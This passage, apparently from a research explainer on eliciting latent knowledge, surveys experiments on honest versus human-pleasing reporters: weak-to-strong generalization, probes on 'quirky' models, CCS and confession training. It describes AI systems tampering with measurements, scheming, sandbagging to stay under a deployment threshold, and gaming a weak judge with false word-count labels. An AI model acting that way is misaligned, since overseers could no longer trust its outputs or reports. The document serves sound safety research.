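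The last penalty is for suspicious patterns across many inputs. Suppose the vault's system sometimes accesses one memory location repeatedly. People see nothing odd in these accesses, but the predictor has learned that they help to corrupt the camera. When they occur, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering that makes the diamond look safe and, independently, a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. People would put both chances at 1%.

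The diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. The honest reporter attributes almost all of this to tampering. Humans consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the human-pleasing reporter reports each in about 25% of cases. It reports both in less than 1% of cases, although they would coincide in about 6% if they were independent. Penalising this unexplained negative correlation favours the honest reporter.

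A bad reporter could pass the check by starting from the human-pleasing answers and adjusting them until the pattern disappears. It would first have to identify where human beliefs are wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal enough of the errors. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human model, consulting that smaller model many times would still take less computation than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues called this argument far from conclusive and thought that some consistency check might well give honesty a large advantage.

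By the end of the 2021 report, Christiano and his colleagues were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental obstacle rather than many technical ones. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case.

Another proposal from the contest was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalise each reporter only for how far it differs from the one before. Honesty may be the simplest policy for a weak predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. This is close to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that begins to use a second, completely different way of predicting. The honest reporter would then need a whole new translation, and adding a human-pleasing part that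 handles only the new method could be a smaller change.

### What if gradient descent cannot find the honest policy?

Even if a penalty gives the honest reporter the lowest total loss, gradient descent may be unable to find it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains this problem using tests for prime numbers.

The Fermat test takes a number n, picks a smaller number a, and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

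Suppose that training rewards a network for recognising primes, and the network learns the Fermat test. It loses points whenever it calls 561 prime, so a better test would have a lower loss. One better test finds that 2¹⁴⁰ leaves the remainder 67 when divided by 561, and that 67² leaves the remainder 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 is not prime. But there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into this one automatically, and mathematicians knew the weaker test long before they found fast, reliable tests in the 1970s.

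Recognising a hacked camera could pose the same difficulty. A predictor might forecast a normal-looking video whether or not the camera has been hacked, but for different reasons, and there might be no efficient way to tell which reason applies. In that case, an objective that gives honesty a perfect score would not help, and neither would examining the network's internals.

Nobody has found a clear example of this, and primes themselves aren't one because good tests for them exist. The post nevertheless gives only about a 20% chance that different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, in a sense strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. So training may be unable to find an honest reporter even if that reporter would tie for the best score.

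### Narrow and general lessons from the same data

Fine-tuned language models give some evidence about which policies are easy to find. When developers fine-tune a chat model on code with security flaws, the examples fit both a narrow policy of writing insecure code and a general policy of behaving badly in all kinds of conversation. Models often pick up some of the general policy, a result known as emergent misalignment.

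Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to make a model learn only the narrow lesson. They varied how the learning rate changed during training, hoping that some runs would fit the training data just as well but behave better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. The model's activations before fine-tuning helped predict how well it would behave on particular test questions afterwards, so its earlier training probably influenced how the lesson spread.

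This suggests that the narrow policy is hard to reach from an ordinary chat model, but the search was limited. All 29 schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used one model and one kind of training data. Changing the learning rate also does not change the objective. Adding a penalty for behaving differently in unrelated conversations would, and might have given the narrow policy the lower loss.

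Minor features of the data can change the result too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models broadly misaligned and then trained them on examples of good behaviour. A few examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Since length affected how the models changed, the ease of learning a general policy does not show that the policy is simpler in any lasting sense.

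### Does the number of policies matter?

According to the counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, a model that behaves well only to gain influence later, because there are so many possible schemers. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith says that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of this argument. Schemers' goals could also be simpler, which training might favour, but Carlsmith finds this argument less persuasive, partly because the gain in simplicity seems small.

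In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reject the argument, partly because the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail on new data, which they often don't. The networks that learned addition modulo 31 show how badly a count can mislead. There are 961 possible sums, and Sager and colleagues kept about 384 of them out of training. Each of those could have any of 31 answers, so 31³⁸⁴ rules (a 573-digit number) fit the training examples perfectly. Only one of these rules is addition, yet the networks trained with Adam got 99.8% of the unseen sums right.

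In reply, some defenders of the counting argument accept that it is wrong to treat every goal as equally likely, but maintain the weaker claim that many kinds of motive would do well in training, so nobody should be confident of getting the intended one. Others point out that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent overfitting, and that nobody has yet done the same for motives.

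The weaker version is a fair reason for caution, but it does not predict which motive training will produce. The reply about overfitting implies that the choice of method can outweigh an enormous difference in numbers, which supports Belrose and Pope on the narrower question of whether numbers predict outcomes.

Counting parameter settings would be more informative than counting rules, since a rule that many settings produce is easier for training to find. But that count still leaves out where training starts and how it updates the weights. In the example of 1 + 1 = 2, infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, but anyone who knows the starting weights and whether there is weight decay can predict almost exactly where training will end.

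### Same method, different seeds

Sometimes the same training method produces a different solution each time. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 times on the same examples, changing only the random seed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

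Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks whether the two sentences share the same words will wrongly predict that it does. McCoy and colleagues think that a learner with weak biases probably favours many solutions equally, and that more consistent results may require stronger biases.

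Researchers later found that the copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, regions of parameter space with higher loss between them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that both kinds build similar features in their early layers and diverge only in the last ones. Small differences early in training may determine which basin a model ends up in. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) supports this, attributing variation between runs to extreme sensitivity to initial conditions rather than to any one random factor.

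That paper also shows that some of the variation between runs comes from the limited number of test questions. Across repeated fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated variation in the models' underlying error rates was only 0.21 points. For the larger version, that estimate was 2.08 points, so its runs really did differ in quality.

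Seeds do not always matter this much. In the study of addition modulo 31, the number of neurons in use varied little between seeds and much more between learning rules. But Varma and colleagues found that the efficiency of both circuits varied considerably between seeds, so a developer who gets an honest reporter from one run can't assume that the next run will also produce one.

Variation between training runs can also help. Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. If each independent run had a 5% chance of producing an honest reporter, 100 runs would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one. A majority vote would lose this advantage because the honest reporters would be outnumbered. The method also requires that no reporter has learned to raise alarms for some other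 reason. And if gradient descent disfavours the honest reporter from every starting point, more seeds may never produce one.

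## Which reporter has training produced in experiments?

It is hard to predict whether the starting model, the update rule and simplicity will together favour the honest reporter, so several groups have trained models on small versions of the problem to see which answers they give.

A fair test needs training questions on which the truth and the evaluator's belief agree, so that honest and human-pleasing reporters earn the same score. It also needs test questions on which the truth and that belief differ, so that the two reporters give different answers. The experimenter must know the truth about the test questions. For the vault, this would mean training on cases 1 to 9 and testing on case 10, with a witness who saw the thief leave with the diamond.

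If the training labels contain predictable mistakes, the human-pleasing reporter scores higher than the honest one, so a dishonest result may reveal little about inductive bias. An honest result is then stronger evidence of a bias towards honesty, because training produced the honest reporter despite its lower score.

Experimenters have to use questions they can answer, so they replace the human evaluator with a less reliable one, such as a small model or an invented character with false beliefs.

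### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models in place of human evaluators. They trained a small "supervisor" on correct answers to some questions, then had it label other questions, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a larger "student" on those labels and marked it against the correct answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is

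gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (comparison model − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the comparison model 80% and the student 72%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also get 60% right, so it would recover none of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts.

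| Task | Gap recovered by plain training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The last task is the one that reward models perform, so the weakest result is also the most relevant to training on human feedback.

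These experiments did not involve a tie, because a student that copied every label, including the mistakes, would have fitted the training data better than one that always answered correctly. Burns and colleagues suggest that students beat their supervisors anyway because pretraining had already taught them much of what the tasks required, and the labels only had to draw out that knowledge.

The short training also helped. With unlimited data, fitting the labels should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

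The students did copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 70 of 100 questions correctly and the student agrees with 82 of its labels. At most 70 of those agreements can be on correct labels, so the student has repeated at least 12 errors. Burns and colleagues often found that agreement was noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

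The student copied less when an extra term in the training loss rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and no method worked well on every task.

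### When the evaluator's errors are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied how hard the supervisor's errors were to predict. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, and it ended up little more accurate than the supervisor. They then made labels of the same accuracy by randomly flipping correct labels. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels, since the errors had no pattern to learn.

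A more extreme experiment added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's verdict and asking what the student thought, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. Plain training recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Training with the extra confidence term recovered 4.6%, down from about 80%.

The encouraging results have a serious limit because the students had never trained on the writings of small language models, so they had no ready-made way of predicting a small model's mistakes. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing will probably be much better at predicting what a human evaluator would say. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may make their results look better than they should.

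Later theory explains why errors that are hard to copy are less harmful. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a student that finds the closest linear fit to its labels. In terms of squared error,

student's error = part of the truth it cannot represent + supervisor's errors that it can represent

In one example, supervisors with the same average error of 5 train students with an error of either 3 or 6, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest component of its supervisor's error. A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how accurate its student will be.

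Other researchers have looked for what stops the student from learning errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations from earlier work, including greater capacity in the student, stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) and stopping training early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training the student for too long.

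The improvement can be large in favourable conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies small two-layer networks in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold drop in the teacher's error goes with a hundredfold drop in the student's. This holds for particularly simple targets, and other targets or stopping times can give a smaller improvement or none.

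Systematic errors are harder for a student to overcome. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most earlier work assumed clean data, whereas real teachers and data often share biases. It finds that students can fail to improve on their teachers when biases are shared. The paper offers a remedy, but human evaluators' mistakes are likely to be systematic too.

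### Truthful for Alice, wrong for Bob

A student model that repeats its supervisor's errors may still represent the correct answers internally. Burns and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. When they trained the probe on correct answers, it got 72% right using a large model that had not been trained on a weak supervisor's labels and 78% using one that had, so training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier for the probe to extract.

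A probe is a very simple reporter, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes a nearly fair test of probes. The team fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. (These names are unrelated to the Alice and Bob policies described earlier.) For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 21 + 32 = 53 and accepts 21 + 32 = 63. The team fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

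The probes were trained on Alice's easy questions. On those questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that tracks the truth scores the same as one that predicts the model's output. The two probes disagree on Bob's questions. This test doesn't involve the evaluator's belief, but the probes tie in the same way as the two reporters.

Mallen and colleagues measured how often a probe scored a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, the best method averaged 0.79. Probes trained to give Bob's answers set the floor at 0.53, and probes trained on the truth in Alice's prompts set the ceiling at 0.87. The method recovered about 75% of the gap between them, although its training had included neither Bob nor any hard questions. When the name changed but the difficulty didn't, the best method recovered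 89%.

Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the subject. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on a set of science questions.

The result also depended on which layer of the network the probe read. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead, even when they did equally well in training, so the training score alone was not enough to choose between layers. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer. This rule needs no answers to Bob's questions, so people could use it when they can't check the hard cases.

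Developers might detect that something has changed even without a probe that reports the truth. The team built a detector using only the network's activations on Alice's easy questions. The best methods distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95.

This is the best evidence for honest generalisation from an exact or nearly exact tie. But the models were learning to answer truthfully for Alice while they learned Bob's errors, which may have helped to preserve their internal representation of the truth. A linear probe is also too simple to simulate an evaluator, so it can only read a simulation that the network already contains. The reporter imagined for the vault would be much larger and could simulate the evaluator itself.

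Roger and colleagues' 2023 benchmark is closer to the vault. It concerns measurement tampering, in which an AI makes the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome. As Mallen and colleagues describe it, Roger's team trained models to predict several measurements, then tried to get them to report the actual outcome, using only examples where the measurements were accurate. Reporting what happened and reporting what the measurements show therefore fit the training examples equally well, but give different answers in the test.

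Mallen and colleagues note that Roger's team did not train the true outcome into the models, which makes the benchmark a less close match for supervising an AI that knows the answer. A reporter may fail on that benchmark because the model never worked out what happened. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, which rules out this explanation for Bob's questions.

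### Consistency instead of labels

If human labels pull a reporter towards human beliefs, developers could try to train it without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". A probe reads the model's activations for each version and gives each a probability of being true, P₁ and P₂. Training then minimises

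loss = (P₁ + P₂ − 1)² + min(P₁, P₂)²

The first part penalises inconsistency, because exactly one of the two answers should be true. The second penalises indecision, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first part by always outputting 0.5.

Suppose the question is "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and the prompt mentions that a professor thinks it is.

| What the probe tracks | P₁ ("yes") | P₂ ("no") | Loss |
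|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The professor's opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, always unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing, accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The truth and the professor's opinion tie for the best possible loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the same loss, such as whether a question contains an even number of words. The probe can give P₁ = 1 and P₂ = 0 whenever a question has the feature, and the reverse whenever it does not. The probabilities then always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero for every question.

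A probe that always gives the wrong answer also has zero loss, so CCS still needs some labels to decide which end of its scale means "true". Which zero-loss feature the probe learns depends on which ones the network represents in a form that a linear probe can read, and on which of those training finds first. CCS removes the direct pressure to copy human labels, but it creates a new class of features with equal scores, and its loss doesn't single out the truth among them.

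In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several other ways of getting answers from a model without labels for the task itself. They also tested training on easy questions with known answers, hoping that what the model learned would carry over to hard ones. They used the open model Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

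In one test, each school-level maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers think the character's agreement lowered accuracy more because the model represents it more prominently.

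The experiments also used political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, all but one type of method produced answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Even training on easy questions with correct labels did not prevent this.

People looking for rare misconduct will also have few examples of it. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested how well they ranked safe commands above malicious ones. Nearly every method scored 0.75 or less, where guessing scores 0.5. The exception was a probe trained only on which of two numbers is larger, which scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

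The methods also gave overconfident scores on questions with no factual answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, their scores were about as extreme for the opinions as for the maths. Combining several probes, or adding some easy labelled questions to an unsupervised method, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

The study left out some approaches, including the confidence term that worked well for Burns and colleagues. Its results agree with those on the Alice and Bob models, where CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on everyone's questions, including hard ones. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the strength of CCS lies in its inductive bias rather than in its ability to do without labels. CCS was also sensitive to wording, and in one model, varying how the questions were phrased cut the share of the gap it recovered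 from 67% to zero.

### Confessions

Besides probing a model's internals, developers can train the model to report on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers a user and then, on request, writes a separate "confession". In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, whether the answer followed them, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. A reward model grades the confession only for honesty. Admitting to a cheat doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and get more for confessing honestly.

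OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had broken its instructions in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations. According to OpenAI, most of the failures to confess came from real confusion, such as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

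In the most informative experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right, and the judge became worse at catching violations. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

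Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by saying that honesty is the path of least resistance. The model will earn more by confessing than by denying if

P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

On this account the two reports are not tied, because honesty earns a higher reward, and this can hold even if the judge is easy to fool. If a false denial works half the time, an honest confession only has to convince the judge more than half the time. Writing a sentence of exactly 12 words may be hard, but pointing out that a sentence has 14 is easy, and so is checking it.

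The inequality can also go the other way. Suppose the model tampers with a measurement so subtly that the judge accepts a denial 99% of the time. An honest confession would require a long technical explanation, which the judge follows and accepts only 90% of the time. Denial then earns more, so training will favour it. The word-count experiment could not reveal this problem, because anyone can check a confession about word counts.

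A commenter on the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues expects this to be typical in the cases that worry people most. The AI does something a human would miss and, when asked about it, says what a human would have said after looking at the obvious signs. It may have learned to answer that way in pretraining, without any scheming. A confession that all is well is then as hard to check as the original work. The commenter still expects confessions to help while AIs are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with.

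Another, more hopeful commenter suggested that language models may already contain something like an honest persona, that training only has to strengthen it, and that a few mistaken rewards would not matter once it was strong enough. Someone replied that training works well despite random mistakes in the rewards, but not despite a consistent bias towards simulating a human's view, so honesty would have to be much stronger from the start than the tendency to simulate that view.

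The reply is right about the direction of the pressure, which is the same as in the theorem on learnable mistakes, but the size of honesty's initial lead also matters. Barak and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to admit this as a failure, where previously it had often said it was unsure. But when no bad behaviour had occurred, its reports were mostly right before training, so some of the honesty came from the starting model.

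The gains were uneven. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), the model found out that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Its confessions appeared to get worse with training, but most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying it did so to stay under the limit. A developer would most want to know that motive. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may honestly answer everything on the confession form and never mention a problem that nobody thought to include.

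One commenter suggested training on many scenarios in which the AI doesn't know exactly how people will evaluate it. A human-pleasing reporter would then have to guess their methods and would sometimes guess wrong, while an honest one wouldn't need to guess. This should help wherever the evaluators are right more often than the AI can predict their judgments, but it can't help with tampering that none of them can recognise.

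### How far do these results carry over?

Plain training recovered anywhere from almost none of the gap to more than half, depending heavily on how easily the model could predict its supervisor, so these experiments give no single rate at which models generalise honestly by default. Honest generalisation is common enough that we can't assume training will produce the human-pleasing reporter. But it occurred least in the experiments with the most obvious alternatives to the truth, such as a verdict stated in the prompt, and a capable language model's knowledge of human opinion may be another such alternative.

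These tests also use questions that people can answer, and they give full credit to a reporter that says what a well-informed person would say. Christiano and colleagues' broader version of the human simulator would therefore pass most of them. A student that outperforms a weak supervisor is not merely copying that supervisor, but this doesn't show that it would report something no human could have worked out.

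Pretraining adds to the problem, because the pretraining text may have included human discussions of the test questions or very similar ones. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this by using image models pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, labelled 56.6% of test images correctly, and two students trained on its labels recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the right labels in pretraining, at least when recognising ordinary objects.

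Experimenters also use the correct answers when they develop their methods. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their results against correct answers while refining their techniques, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer to probe by how well CCS did on the unmodified maths problems. Developers who can't check the answers can't tune a method this way, and Canavan and colleagues warn that the method could then fail unnoticed.

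More unlabelled data would not always reveal such a failure. Li and Cai construct two worlds that share the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students, and differ only in the correct labels. The student trained on one supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Without any correct labels, every method of judging whether the student has improved on its supervisor will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

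Li and Cai also show that the missing information can be small, so a modest number of correct labels may show which supervisor to trust, provided they bear on the part of the truth that is in doubt. For ordinary tasks, developers can pay experts for these labels. If no expert can tell that a camera has been hacked, developers would have to rely on labels from easier cases and argue that the reporter treats both kinds of case alike.
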